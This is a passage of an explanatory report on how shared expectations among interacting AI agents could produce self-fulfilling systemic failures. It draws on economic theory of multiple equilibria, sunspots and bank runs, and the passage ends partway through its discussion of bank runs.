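# Self-fulfilling prophecies among interacting AI agents: how shared beliefs alone could cause systemic failures

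## What makes a prophecy self-fulfilling, and why it matters for AI agents

A self-fulfilling prophecy is a belief that comes true because people hold it and act on it. The sociologist Robert K. Merton coined the phrase in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). In his example, a rumour that a sound bank is insolvent ruins the bank once enough depositors believe it. Economists study a stricter version, in which each decision-maker does what is best given what it expects the others to do. They ask whether more than one set of expectations could turn out right. If so, a system can end up in a bad state because everyone expected it, even though the system's resources and rules would have supported a good one.

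AI agents now make purchases, trade and write software, sometimes alongside other agents whose actions affect the result. Solomon (2026), in *When AI agents interact*, warned organisations that combining safe agents does not guarantee a safe system. Self-fulfilling expectations could cause a system to fail even if every agent in it works properly, forecasts correctly and responds sensibly to its forecast.

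The agents discussed here are learned policies, which are rules that training has produced for choosing actions based on observations. One example is a program that has learned by trial and error when to buy and sell. Much of the recent evidence concerns language-model agents, which are large language models that someone has given a goal, information and the means to act. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes how these agents work in a loop. The model plans a step, the surrounding software carries it out and returns the result, and the model plans again.

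Here, an AI agent expects a failure if it forecasts one when asked, or if it takes the action that would be best for someone who thought failure was likely. An agent can meet one of these conditions without meeting the other, and neither requires it to have beliefs as a person does. Economic theory assumes that agents choose the best action given their beliefs, but a learned policy does so only as far as its training made it. Results from economic theory therefore may not hold for agents with learned policies.

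### Ten agents and one service

Suppose ten AI agents, each working for a different company, share a computing service. Each agent can reserve capacity early or wait until it needs some. The service fails if more than six of them reserve early. An agent that reserves early gets a payoff of 1 whether or not the service fails. An agent that waits gets 2 if the service keeps running and 0 if it fails. The system's *fundamentals* are everything about it except the agents' beliefs, which here means these payoffs and the service's capacity and rules.

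For any one agent, the best choice depends on how many of the other nine reserve:

| Other agents that reserve | Payoff from waiting | Payoff from reserving |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 6 | 2 | 1 |
| 7 to 9 | 0 | 1 |

If all ten wait, the service holds and each gets 2. An agent that reserved instead would get only 1. If all ten reserve, the service fails and each gets 1, but an agent that waited would get 0, because nine reservations are still enough to make the service fail. Each of these outcomes is an *equilibrium*, a state in which each agent does the best it can given what the others do, and the agents' expectations prove correct. When two or more equilibria exist under the same fundamentals, they are called *multiple equilibria*. No other combination of fixed choices is an equilibrium here, because with one to six reservations, the agents that reserved would have done better to wait, and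 with seven to nine, the agents that waited would have done better to reserve.

Which equilibrium occurs depends on what the agents believe. Let *q* be the probability that an agent assigns to failure. Waiting is worth 2(1 − *q*) on average and reserving is worth 1, so the agent reserves if *q* is above one half. It may do so without having seen any sign that the service is weak. A waiting agent loses out only if at least seven of the other nine reserve, so *q* depends on what the agent expects them to do. If it expects them to choose independently, it reserves when it thinks each has more than about a 71 per cent chance of reserving. If it expects all nine to do the same thing, perhaps because they run on the same model, it reserves when it thinks there is more than a 50 per cent chance that they will reserve.

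The service fails only if at least seven of the ten agents reserve, so one worried agent cannot bring it down; the beliefs have to be shared. If only three reserve, the service holds and each of the three forgoes a point. Once all ten reserve, the service recovers only if at least four go back to waiting at the same moment. If fewer do, they get nothing.

Self-fulfilling prophecies of this kind depend on *strategic complementarity*, which means that an action benefits an agent more when more of the others take it. Reserving instead of waiting loses an agent 1 when few others reserve and gains it 1 when most do. Cooper and John (1988), in *Coordinating Coordination Failures in Keynesian Models*, analysed a general game whose players choose an action, such as effort, on a continuous scale. They proved that multiple symmetric equilibria require complementarity, but that complementarity alone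 is not sufficient. Somewhere on the scale, an agent's best action must also rise at least one for one when all the others raise theirs together. Multiple equilibria among AI agents therefore require a strong incentive to follow one another, not just some incentive.

Giving the agents a common purpose would not remove the danger in this example. Even if all ten aimed to maximise the group's total payoff, universal reserving would remain an equilibrium, because it yields 10 in total and a single agent that switched to waiting would lower the total to 9. Universal waiting would yield 20, but no agent can bring it about alone.

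Communication is a better remedy. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out that agents with the same preferences can coordinate by having one announce its action and the rest follow, since none of them gains by lying. They expect such coordination problems to shrink as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about others, except where decisions take a split second or communication requires too many resources. The ten agents could use such an announcement, but it would have to reach enough of them and each would have to expect the others to act on it, so this remedy also depends on shared beliefs.

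### A three-part test

A *belief-driven failure* is a bad outcome that is an equilibrium, under fundamentals that also support a better one, and that comes about because agents expect it. The example satisfies three conditions, and a suspected case should satisfy all of them:

1. The same fundamentals support at least two outcomes.
2. In each outcome, expectations are correct.
3. A change of belief alone moves the system from one outcome to the other.

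To meet the first condition, an investigator has to show that the better outcome was possible under the existing payoffs, rules and capacity. A crash alone is not evidence of that. If the service could carry only five users, ten agents who expected it to fail predicted correctly.

Requiring correct expectations rules out plain miscoordination, in which agents' beliefs do not fit together. Hammond and colleagues produced an example with two language models, one trained on the American convention of pulling over to the right for emergency vehicles and the other on an Indian convention of pulling over to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. Either convention would have worked if both drivers had learned it. In a belief-driven failure, the agents do coordinate, but on the wrong outcome.

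The third condition is a counterfactual, and sociologists use a similar one. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, gives the example of a teacher who expects a pupil to excel. The expectation made the difference if the pupil would have done worse with a teacher who expected less, but not if the pupil was able enough to excel either way. Biggs also requires, as economists do not, that at least some of those involved mistakenly think their belief merely reflects the facts. He therefore excludes conventions such as driving on the left, which every driver understands. The ten agents may understand their situation completely and still reserve, since an agent that knows the service will fail only because everyone is reserving has the same reason to reserve as one that blames the hardware.

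The test does not depend on why the belief changed. The cause might be a false report, a misread forecast, or even a random signal that doesn't affect fundamentals, which economists call a sunspot. In some economic models, beliefs determine which of a continuum of paths the economy follows, rather than which of two outcomes occurs. Economists call this indeterminacy.

Outside an experiment, it is hard to show that belief alone caused an outcome. Biggs regards experiments that manipulate belief as the strongest proof, but people don't always believe what they are told. In one caffeine study he cites, a third of those who were given a placebo, and told so, believed they had received caffeine. Experiments on AI agents are easier in one respect, because experimenters can restart the same agents with the same payoffs and change only what each observes about the others' likely behaviour. They still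 need to check that the new text changed the agents' forecasts and did not act as a hint about the desired answer.

### Four failures that look similar

Many agents can fail together because they all make the same mistake. Reid and colleagues note that when an organisation runs many instances of one agent design, a single flaw recurs in every copy. For example, all ten agents might misread the service's time zone and book capacity for the wrong day. Each would have failed on its own, so an engineer who repairs one agent has solved that agent's problem. Repairing one agent doesn't change its behaviour when the agents reserve capacity because the others do. Even with perfect information, it will keep reserving, since that is still its best choice while the other nine do. The two kinds of failure can also occur in sequence. Ten copies of a model might all misread a harmless status message as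 a warning and reserve at once, which makes the service really fail. Even after the error is discovered, no agent backs out, because the payoffs still favour reserving while the others do.

Herding, in the sense of copying others because they may know something, is harder to distinguish from a self-fulfilling prophecy. Suppose the ten agents choose in turn between two data suppliers, and each has run its own rough quality check and can see the earlier choices. If the first few pick supplier A, a later agent may sensibly conclude that they have better information and disregard its own check, and all ten may end up with the worse supplier. Their choices don't change the quality of A's data, so publishing the true quality would break up the herd. Publishing the true capacity of the shared service would change nothing, because the agents that reserve already know it. Reid and colleagues describe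 how agents may act on market or reputation signals that each action in turn affects, and either process could operate through such signals. Telling which is at work requires checking whether the others' actions change an agent's payoff or only its information.

A real shock can also grow as agents react to it. Cooper and John calculate that if an agent raises its action by 0.8 when all the others raise theirs by 1, a disturbance that would by itself shift one agent's action by one unit shifts the sum of all actions by 1/(1 − 0.8), or five units. There is only one equilibrium throughout, and it moves because the fundamentals do, though an observer might well blame panic for such a large effect. If the disturbance is reversed, the old outcome returns, whereas the ten agents in the bad equilibrium can stay there long after the power cut that alarmed them has ended.

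Historical records seldom allow such a clean comparison, because a real shock may also tip a system from one equilibrium to another. Biggs describes how economic historians handle this problem when they study bank failures. They try to predict failures from balance sheets and outside shocks, and regard self-fulfilling panic as plausible where these don't fully explain the failures. But an unexplained failure may equally reflect some fundamental that nobody measured.

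Finally, a group may be stuck in a bad outcome because there is no other equilibrium. In a variant of the example, the service never breaks down but slows a little with every reservation. Each agent starts with 2. Reserving gives an agent 1 but reduces the payoff of each of the ten agents, itself included, by 0.3. An agent therefore gains 0.7 by reserving, whatever it expects the others to do, so optimism doesn't help. When all ten reserve, each is left with 0. Hammond and colleagues class the depletion of a common resource as a conflict of interest. A charge on reservations would address that conflict. So would the common purpose that failed to help earlier, because an agent that cared about the group's total would see that its reservation adds 1 and destroys 3.

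### Where AI agents already meet

Most deployed agents still interact little with one another. Reid and colleagues consulted industry in mid-2026 and found that organisations rarely build systems of deliberately connected agents. Where companies chain several agents to serve customers, one typically hands the task to the next, and often only one is active at a time. These agents therefore have few opportunities to act on expectations about each other.

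Software work is the main exception they report. Coding agents start worker agents to do parts of a job in parallel, and different employees' assistants can encounter each other through shared documents, calendars and codebases. Complementarity is easy to imagine here, for instance when careful work on one component is wasted unless the others are sound.

Agents also buy things. In January 2026, Mastercard launched a service in Australia that lets holders of some bank cards authorise an agent to complete purchases, and Reid and colleagues report equivalent launches by Visa and Stripe. An ordinary purchase gives the next agent no particular reason to make the same one, but when stock is short, an agent that expects the others to buy first has a reason to buy before they do.

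Shared computing is closer to the ten-agent example. Reid and colleagues list mismanagement of shared resources among the failures to expect when organisations with divergent interests deploy agents in a common environment. The example suggests that this can happen even when those interests diverge only slightly. Electricity networks raise similar questions. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) presents a hypothetical smart-grid scenario in which trading agents herd and make the market volatile.

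Finance is the clearest example of the required payoffs, because selling early is worth more to a trader who expects others to sell. Hammond and colleagues reported in early 2025 that groups of AI agents, though still rare, were already trading million-dollar assets. Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, describes autonomous trading as moving from prototype to early deployment, and thinks that in the near term agents will most likely advise, monitor and execute within limits under human supervision. Supervision should slow a rush to sell and may catch an agent that has misread the news. It offers less protection when the agent correctly expects other traders to sell, because the supervisor then has the same reason to sell.

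## Economic theory: how beliefs alone can move an economy

The ten agents that shared a computing service each chose once and had to guess what the others were doing at that moment. Economists working on self-fulfilling beliefs have mostly studied expectations about the future. Output today may depend on the output people expect tomorrow, and output tomorrow may depend in turn on what they then expect for the day after. A short equation shows when beliefs alone can move the outcome in such a chain.

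### A chain of expectations

Let x(t) be the distance of some quantity, say output, from its normal level in period t, and suppose that

x(t) = a·E[x(t+1)]

Here E[x(t+1)] is the average value of next period's x, given everything people know in period t. The number a measures how strongly today's outcome responds to the one people expect tomorrow. Economists usually assume *rational expectations*, which means that people forecast with the true probabilities, though they may still be surprised by what happens. The normal level, x = 0 in every period, always satisfies the equation, and the question is whether there are other solutions.

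If a = 0.5, x can be 1 today only if people expect it to be 2 tomorrow, and tomorrow they must expect 4 for the day after. If output has any limit, these expectations cannot all come true. Repeatedly substituting the equation into itself gives x(t) = a^k·E[x(t+k)] for any number of periods k. If |a| is below 1 and x is bounded, the right-hand side shrinks to zero as k grows, so x = 0 is the only bounded solution. Economists call an equilibrium *determinate* when no other equilibrium lies close to it.

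Now take a = 2. For x to be 1 today, people need to expect only 0.5 tomorrow and 0.25 the day after. Such a path is perfectly credible, and one exists for every starting value. New surprises can also arrive along the way, because

x(t+1) = x(t)/a + e(t+1)

solves the original equation for any random disturbance e that averages zero given what people knew beforehand. The expected value of x(t+1) is then x(t)/a, and multiplying it by a gives back x(t). If no disturbance is larger than 1, x stays between −2 and 2 forever once it starts there. The equation leaves open how large e is and what it depends on.

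This is indeterminacy, meaning that a continuum of paths leads back to the same steady state (a level that persists once the economy reaches it). The threshold of 1 resembles Cooper and John's one-for-one condition for multiple equilibria, except that here what happens today responds to what people expect tomorrow.

The disturbance e can be tied to anything people watch. When it follows a signal with no bearing on fundamentals, called a sunspot, the result is a *sunspot equilibrium*, in which outcomes depend on the signal because agents expect them to. *Sunspot Equilibrium* (Shell, 2007) explains that the name is a spoof on the Victorian economist Jevons, who seriously tried to link the business cycle to actual sunspots.

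Sunspots can also matter without a chain of future expectations. The ten agents might all watch a coloured light and reserve capacity when it is red but wait when it is green. Each would be doing its best given what the others did, and the service would fail whenever the light was red. This is a lottery over the two equilibria that exist without the light. Sunspot equilibria can take that form, but Shell points out that they typically do not. The equation above has only one steady state, and the signal moves the economy among the many paths that lead back to it.

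### Azariadis: workers who save in money

Azariadis (1981), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, added sunspots to a model economy in which people choose how much to work. It is an overlapping-generations model, meaning that in each period young people live alongside old people who were young the period before.

People live for two periods. The young work n hours, and each hour produces one unit of a good that cannot be stored. They sell the goods to the old for money and spend it all when they are old themselves. The money stock M is constant. A person gets utility u(c) from consuming c units when old and disutility v(n) from working n hours when young. The utility of one more unit of consumption is u', and the disutility of one more hour of work is v'. Next period's output, price and consumption are n', p' and c'.

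An extra hour of work earns p, which will buy p/p' goods next period. The young therefore work up to the point where v'(n) = E[(p/p')·u'(c')]. Since the old spend the whole money stock on current output, p·n = M in every period, and so p/p' equals n'/n. The old also consume everything the next generation produces, which makes c' equal to n'. Substituting both and multiplying through by n gives

n·v'(n) = E[n'·u'(n')]

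Output today depends only on the output people expect tomorrow. The young value money only because they expect the next generation to work for it.

A change in a signal can by itself move output between a low level L and a high level H only if labour supply bends backward, meaning that people work less when they expect each hour to buy more. To see why, suppose instead that n·u'(n) rises with n, as it does when labour supply slopes upward. The right-hand side of the equation is an average of its values at L and H, so in the low state it is at least L·u'(L). Therefore v'(L) is at least u'(L), which means that at low output the last hour of work is at least as burdensome as a unit of consumption is valuable. The same reasoning in the high state makes v'(H) at most u'(H). But an extra hour is never less tiring when people work more, and an extra unit of consumption is less valuable when they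 consume more, so v'(H) must also exceed u'(H). This is a contradiction, so n·u'(n) must fall somewhere between L and H.

For an illustration, let u'(c) = c^(−4) and v' = 1. These are people who badly want to avoid a poor old age and who find every hour equally tiring. The equation becomes n = E[n'^(−3)], with a steady state at n = 1. Output can also alternate between 0.8 and 1.2 forever, provided the signal has the right probabilities:

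| | Low period | High period |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Price, if the money stock is 1 | 1.25 | 0.83 |
| Chance that the next period is low | 0.161 | 0.452 |
| Expected purchasing power next period of money that buys one good now | 1.42 | 0.85 |

In a low period, 0.161 × 0.8^(−3) + 0.839 × 1.2^(−3) equals 0.8, and the corresponding sum in a high period is 1.2. The young in a low period expect their savings to gain value, so they can provide for old age with less work. Their low output makes prices high now and likely to fall later. Everyone forecasts correctly, and the signal does not affect tastes or technology.

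The example also shows how strict the requirements are. Near the steady state, it reduces to the equation at the start of this section with a = −3. If u'(c) were c^(−1.5), labour supply would still bend backward, but a would be −0.5 and no signal could move output. Even with a = −3, a signal can move output only if people can use its value today to predict its value tomorrow. If a low period were equally likely to follow either state, the two generations would face identical prospects and work equally hard.

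*Sunspots and Cycles* (Azariadis and Guesnerie, 1986) gave a sufficient condition for two-state equilibria of this kind and compared them with regular cycles. According to Shell, roughly, where people can condition their expectations on sunspots, they can also condition them on the date. The illustration is an exception, because strict alternation between two levels would require n = n^9, which among positive numbers holds only for n = 1.

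### Farmer and Woodford: two steady states, one of them open to beliefs

Backward-bending labour supply is a special assumption, and Farmer and Woodford did without it in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies and the Business Cycle* (1997; circulated since 1984). They started from Robert Lucas's 1972 model, in which producers on separate islands see the price of their own good but not the state of the whole economy. When that price rises, producers cannot tell whether demand for their good has grown or there is more money in the economy, so they produce more either way. This explained why output and inflation tend to rise together, a relation known as the Phillips curve. Farmer and Woodford removed the confusion between the two causes and found that the Phillips curve still appeared in some equilibria, now produced by beliefs.

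A stripped-down version again has young workers who save in money. Consumption in old age is worth its own amount, u(c) = c, and working n hours costs n²/2. A government also buys g units of output each period and pays with newly printed money. The extra hour now costs n, so the young choose n = E[p/p']. They hold p·n in money at the end of the period. Next period they use it to buy whatever the government leaves, so that p'·(n' − g) = p·n, and p/p' equals (n' − g)/n. Putting the two together gives

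n(t)² = E[n(t+1) − g]

In a steady state, n² − n + g = 0. With g = 0.2 this has two solutions, 0.276 and 0.724, and both finance the same government purchases. At the upper one, people hold plenty of money, so inflation of 38 per cent per period raises enough revenue. At the lower one, people hold little money because they expect it to lose value quickly. The government must then print so much that prices rise by 262 per cent per period, and money does lose value quickly, as they expected. A generation's utility is n²/2, which is 0.262 at the upper steady state and 0.038 at the lower. Because the same fundamentals support both, an economy that is at the lower steady state because people expect high inflation is a belief-driven failure.

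The two also differ in how they respond to small changes of belief. Without surprises the equation reads n(t+1) = n(t)² + g, and the slope of that relation is 2n. At the lower steady state the slope is 0.553, so a deviation shrinks by almost half each period. At the upper it is 1.447 and deviations grow. Suppose that in each case people become a little more optimistic about the value of money and output rises by 0.05:

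| Periods after the change | Output, starting from 0.276 | Output, starting from 0.724 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.326 | 0.774 |
| 1 | 0.307 | 0.798 |
| 2 | 0.294 | 0.838 |
| 3 | 0.286 | 0.901 |
| 4 | 0.282 | 1.013 |
| 5 | 0.280 | 1.226 |

The path in the middle column is an equilibrium because optimism raises output, which then drifts back exactly as people expected. The path in the right column grows without limit, so it cannot be an equilibrium in an economy with a finite working day. The lower steady state is therefore indeterminate, and the upper one is determinate.

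Farmer and Woodford built lasting fluctuations by randomising over the paths that lead to the indeterminate steady state. In this version n(t+1) = n(t)² + g + e(t+1), where e again averages zero. Each rule that ties e to some signal gives a different equilibrium, which is what Farmer and Woodford mean when they describe their equilibria as indexed by beliefs. The disturbances must be small enough to leave the old something to buy. If they never exceed 0.04 in either direction, output that starts between 0.2 and 0.4 stays in that range.

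Determinacy only partly protects the upper steady state. A fall of 0.05 from 0.724 starts a path that runs down to 0.276, and this path is also an equilibrium. If people had assigned that fall a positive probability, they would also have had to allow for an offsetting rise, and any rise leads to the explosive path. Rational expectations therefore rule out a random collapse that people knew might happen, but not a change of belief that nobody had thought possible.

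### When sunspots cannot matter

In *Do Sunspots Matter?*, Cass and Shell (1983) asked which features of an economy allow a meaningless signal to affect outcomes. Their model is a simple exchange economy with two goods, a finite number of consumers and two states of the world, "sunspots" and "no sunspots". Each consumer owns the same goods and has the same tastes in both states. Consumers dislike risk and agree on the probabilities. Before the state is known, they can trade claims to goods that are delivered in only one state.

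Sunspots have no effect in that economy, a result Shell calls the immunity theorem. If somebody's consumption depended on the sunspot in equilibrium, each person could instead consume their average over the two states. This is feasible because total resources are the same in both states. Everyone whose consumption varied would prefer the average because they dislike risk. But in a competitive equilibrium with complete markets, no feasible change can benefit some people without harming others, so no such equilibrium exists. For example, if two people each own 10 units in both states and the states are equally likely, neither has a reason to accept 12 units in one state and 8 in the other.

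The result holds only if the two agree about probabilities. If one thinks sunspots are likely and the other doubts it, they will bet against each other, and their consumption will depend on the signal. Cass and Shell regarded this case as too easy and kept beliefs identical for the rest of the paper.

Cass and Shell were more interested in who is able to trade. Some consumers in their model are born after the sunspot state is known, so they cannot insure against it, and this can be enough for sunspots to matter. If nobody can trade claims beforehand, sunspots can matter exactly when the economy already has two or more ordinary equilibria, because people may expect one set of prices after sunspots and another otherwise. Cass and Shell also construct an example in which two consumers can insure and a third cannot. The economy in that example has only one equilibrium without sunspots, but a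 sunspot equilibrium also exists. Finding a single equilibrium when the signal is ignored therefore does not show that the signal is harmless.

Shell's later survey lists other features of an economy that can let sunspots matter: missing insurance markets, an infinite time horizon, goods or jobs that cannot be divided, and firms or traders large enough to influence prices. None of them guarantees that sunspots will matter. Shell cites work by Antinolfi and Keister in which a few well-chosen financial options protect an economy from sunspots, even when there are many sunspot states. In *Correlated Equilibria and Sunspots*, Maskin and Tirole (1987) studied a small two-period economy in which sunspots had an effect only under two unusual conditions. People had to observe signals that were related but not identical, and at least one product had to be a Giffen good, which people buy more of when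 its price rises.

The theorem suggests an obvious objection to using sunspots to explain real events. If a signal caused large swings, somebody could profit by selling insurance against it, and the insurance would end the swings. Woodford (1987), in *Three Questions about Sunspot Equilibria as an Explanation of Economic Fluctuations*, replied that people in Azariadis's economy would need insurance against being young at the wrong time, which nobody can buy before birth. Markets that open to people after birth leave all of Azariadis's equilibria in place. Azariadis had answered the objection differently, arguing that people would switch to a signal nobody had insured against. Woodford found this unsatisfying, because a signal conspicuous enough to coordinate a population is also an obvious thing to insure against.

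Whether such fluctuations do harm depends partly on how welfare is measured. In the Azariadis illustration, a generation that is young in a low period is better off than it would be with constant output (a utility of −1.07 against −1.33), while one that is young in a high period is worse off (−1.60). Averaged over time, the fluctuations lower utility to −1.41, so a planner who judges by the average would suppress them. Cass and Shell imagine a man born in the worse state replying that he was never the person who would have been born in the better one, so his average prospects are no comfort. If people born in different states count as different people, no reallocation can improve on a market equilibrium in their model without harming somebody. Farmer and Woodford's lower steady state is harmful by either measure, because it is worse for every generation.

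### Curiosities or business cycles?

Many economists accepted the mathematics but doubted its relevance. Farmer (2019), in *The Indeterminacy School in Macroeconomics*, concedes that the extra equilibria in overlapping-generations models look like mere curiosities at first. Without randomness, almost all of them are paths that converge to a steady state, so they seem to describe temporary episodes that nobody would ever observe. But he argues that when people face an uncertain future, repeated shocks to their beliefs keep the fluctuations from dying out.

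Another problem was that each period in a model with two periods of life lasts decades, whereas recessions come and go within a few years. Shell describes how Benhabib and Farmer responded in 1994 by starting from the standard business-cycle model of the day, in which one representative household lives forever. Beliefs alone cannot move the economy in that model, because its equilibrium is the plan that a single sensible planner would choose. Benhabib and Farmer added a spillover between firms, so that each produces more when total production is higher and the economy as a whole has increasing returns to scale. Optimism can then justify itself, again through strategic complementarity, because investment and work pay better when everyone invests and works more.

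Farmer and Guo gave such a model realistic numbers and reproduced the main features of business cycles with sunspots as the only source of disturbance. The early versions needed implausibly strong spillovers, but in 1998 Wen let firms vary how intensively they use their machines, which reduced the required spillover to a size Shell considers more reasonable. Woodford's *Self-Fulfilling Expectations and Fluctuations in Aggregate Demand* (1990) produces sunspot fluctuations through a different mechanism. Firms in his model cannot always sell all they want, so a change in expected demand changes investment today, which affects today's demand through a multiplier.

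A model that matches the data without any shock to fundamentals shows only that beliefs could produce business cycles, not that they do. The title of a 1996 paper by Kamihigashi states that real business cycles and sunspot fluctuations are "observationally equivalent". When output rises, an economist may find that better technology and optimism both fit the same figures.

Determinacy has nevertheless become a practical concern in monetary policy. Farmer writes the standard model that central banks use as X(t) = A·E[X(t+1)] plus constants and shocks, where X lists the interest rate, inflation and output, and A is a table of coefficients. The test that |a| is below 1 becomes a test that all the eigenvalues of A, which measure how strongly it stretches, are below 1 in size. In a simplified case with constant output, the central bank sets the interest rate at φ times inflation, and lenders demand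 a rate that rises one for one with the inflation they expect. Inflation today then equals expected inflation divided by φ, so a is 1/φ. If φ is 1.5, a is 0.67 and expectations cannot move inflation by themselves, but if φ is 0.8, a is 1.25 and they can. By this standard, Farmer judges that American policy responded too weakly before 1979 and from 2009 to 2017.

Changing a rule may thus remove self-fulfilling outcomes or create them. In a model where people must hold cash before they can buy, Woodford found that slower growth of the money supply always looks better if one compares only steady states. But below some critical rate, expectations feed back on prices strongly enough for sunspot equilibria to exist, and people can be worse off in these than with faster money growth. He concluded that assuming such equilibria away may discard a model's most important prediction. Economists can also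 test this prediction by comparing the stability of countries and periods with different institutions.

Farmer extends the argument with a model he built with Zabczyk in 2019, in which people live for 62 periods and their incomes over a lifetime follow American data. Fundamentals in this model leave two quantities undetermined instead of one. A vigorous interest-rate rule and a fixed plan for taxes and spending do not determine them, even together. Farmer concludes that economists should treat beliefs as a separate fundamental alongside tastes, resources and technology, so a complete theory needs a rule for how people form beliefs. (This report does not count beliefs as fundamentals.) He also acknowledges that in most of the earlier work the economy fluctuates mildly around an efficient level, which does not explain the Great Depression. His own later models drop the assumption that wages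 balance the supply of labour and the demand for it, and a change in beliefs can then raise unemployment permanently.

It is unclear how people would come to watch the same meaningless signal, because responding to it makes sense only once a large part of the population already responds in the same way. Woodford thought people were most likely to coordinate on a small real shock, which everybody has some reason to watch. In an indeterminate economy, there are equilibria in which people respond to such a shock far more than its size warrants. In the equation, e can be any multiple of a real disturbance. Whether people or machines would learn to respond this way is a question for the theory of learning.

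### What AI agents would have to satisfy

The decision-makers in these models don't have to be human, but the models require a particular structure, and a group of AI agents might lack any part of it.

For beliefs alone to move a system of AI agents, the agents' actions would have to depend strongly on what they expect of one another. In a continuing system, a one-unit change in the outcome the agents expect next period must move today's outcome by more than one unit. An operator could measure this response by altering the agents' forecasts in a test and recording the total effect. Trading agents that follow expected prices might exceed the threshold, but agents that only pass a task down a line probably would not.

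A system with a known end is safer in one respect, because if everyone knows that x will be zero on the last day, the equation makes it zero on the day before, and so on back to the start. Many jobs given to AI agents have a known end, but markets and shared computing services do not. Even a known end does not prevent the kind of failure in the ten-agent example, which has two equilibria within a single round of choices.

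Enough agents would also have to respond to the same signal, or to closely related ones. Human populations may struggle to agree on a sunspot, but agents that run on the same model and read the same news feed could all respond to one without any agreement. The signal might be as minor as the wording of a status message.

The protection in Cass and Shell's theorem applies only if everyone affected can insure against the signal by trading beforehand. Most AI agents have no market for this. An agent started after the news has broken is like the late-born consumers in their model, although the company that owns it existed earlier and could have bought insurance. The theorem also assumes that people affect one another only through prices. Ten agents that can overload a service affect one another directly, so insurance would spread the losses from a failure without necessarily removing the reason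 to reserve early.

Rational expectations are the hardest condition to carry over to AI agents. In the Azariadis illustration, the young know that a low period follows a low one with probability 0.161, and they choose their hours accordingly. A learned policy has only the forecasts and responses that its training produced. Once training stops, its response to each signal is fixed, something like the belief rule that Farmer wants economists to specify. Indeterminacy then concerns which policy the training produces more than what the finished agents do. Trained agents could also respond to a signal in a self-reinforcing way without forecasting correctly. That would be dangerous, but it would not be an equilibrium, so the results described here would not apply. Imperfect forecasts also make a determinate equilibrium less secure. Farmer and Woodford's upper steady state is secure only against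 changes of belief whose probability people know in advance. An operator who replaces the model behind a thousand agents overnight may cause a change that no agent had allowed for.

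## Theory of runs: when two outcomes are possible and when only one is

Depositors in a bank run have to guess only what the others are doing now, so a run does not need a long chain of expectations. Economists can therefore calculate when a run is possible and which rules eliminate that possibility. They can also ask whether both outcomes, a run and no run, would still be possible if depositors had slightly different information. This matters for AI agents because many of them may have exactly the same information.

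### A bank with 100 depositors

*Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (Diamond and Dybvig, 1983) models a bank that invests for the long term but lets depositors withdraw at any time. Suppose 100 people deposit 1 each and the bank puts it all into a project. The project pays 1.1 per unit at maturity, but the bank recovers only 0.8 per unit if it sells early. Twenty depositors will need cash before maturity, and nobody knows in advance which twenty. The bank pays 1 to anyone who withdraws early, in order of arrival, and divides the project's final yield among those who wait.

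To pay out 1 early, the bank must sell 1.25 units of the project. If w people withdraw, each person who waits gets

1.1 × (100 − 1.25w) / (100 − w)

until the bank runs out of assets at w = 80. A depositor who does not need cash therefore faces these payoffs:

| Others who withdraw | Payoff from waiting | Payoff from withdrawing |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.03 | 1 |
| 26 | 1.003 | 1 |
| 27 | 0.998 | 1 |
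| 50 | 0.83 | 1 |
| 99 | 0 | 0.8 on average |

Depositors do better by waiting if fewer than about 27 people withdraw. If they expect only the 20 who need cash to withdraw, the other 80 wait, and the expectation is correct. If they expect everyone to withdraw, they all queue, because anyone who waited would be certain to get nothing. The first 80 in the queue get 1 each and the last 20 get nothing, so this expectation is correct too.

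Some readers have objected that the project in this model carries no risk, while real bank assets do. Dybvig (2023) replied in his Nobel lecture, *Multiple Equilibria*, that this was deliberate. Everybody knows that a bank with bad loans can fail, and the model shows that a bank with perfectly good loans can fail too.

How far beliefs must move to cause a run depends on the bank's terms. Diamond (2007), in *Banks and Liquidity Creation*, gives an example in which 25 of 100 depositors need cash and the rest should run only if they expect more than 56 withdrawals. Because 56 is far above 25, he argues that a run must start with something that nearly all depositors see and believe others see. A newspaper story would be enough, even if many readers know it is wrong, because they may still expect others to act on it.

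### Why anyone deposits, and how to prevent a run

Someone who invested in the project directly would have 0.8 if they needed cash early and 1.1 if they didn't. The bank offers 1 and 1.03 in those two cases. Its average payoff is slightly lower (1.025 against 1.04), but people who dislike risk enough will prefer it. They would not deposit if they knew a run was coming, which seems to rule out runs. Diamond and Dybvig suggested that people might accept a small chance of a run triggered by some signal they all observe, possibly a sunspot.

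*Equilibrium Bank Runs* (Peck and Shell, 2003) works this out for a bank that can also cut its payments as withdrawals mount. In its example with two depositors, welfare is 0.274 if there is no run and 0.005 if there is one. By the same formula, welfare is 0.067 if each person invests alone, so they would prefer this bank unless the chance of a run exceeded about 77 per cent. The bank can make itself run-proof by paying the first person to withdraw 3.146 instead of 3.148, which lowers no-run welfare by about 0.002. On these figures, the change is worth making once the chance of a run exceeds about 0.9 per cent. Peck and Shell found that below such a cutoff, the best contract leaves runs possible.

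Banks have stopped runs by suspending withdrawals. If the bank with 100 depositors refuses to pay more than 20 people early, those who wait get 1.03 however long the queue is. Depositors who don't need cash then have no reason to join it, so the bank never has to refuse anyone. Any limit from 20 to 26 would prevent a run.

Diamond and Dybvig note that this remedy works perfectly only if the bank knows how many people need cash. Suppose 35 do on some days. A limit of 26 turns nine of them away, while a limit of 35 leaves those who wait with 0.95, which gives them a reason to run. The threat to suspend payments must also be credible. Suspension hurts people who need cash and have not yet reached the counter, so an authority that cares about them will be tempted to keep paying. Ennis and Keister showed in *Banking Panics and Policy Responses* (2010) that self-fulfilling runs easily return when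 the authority cannot commit in advance. Dybvig adds that depositors who expect a bank to suspend payments may hurry to withdraw first.

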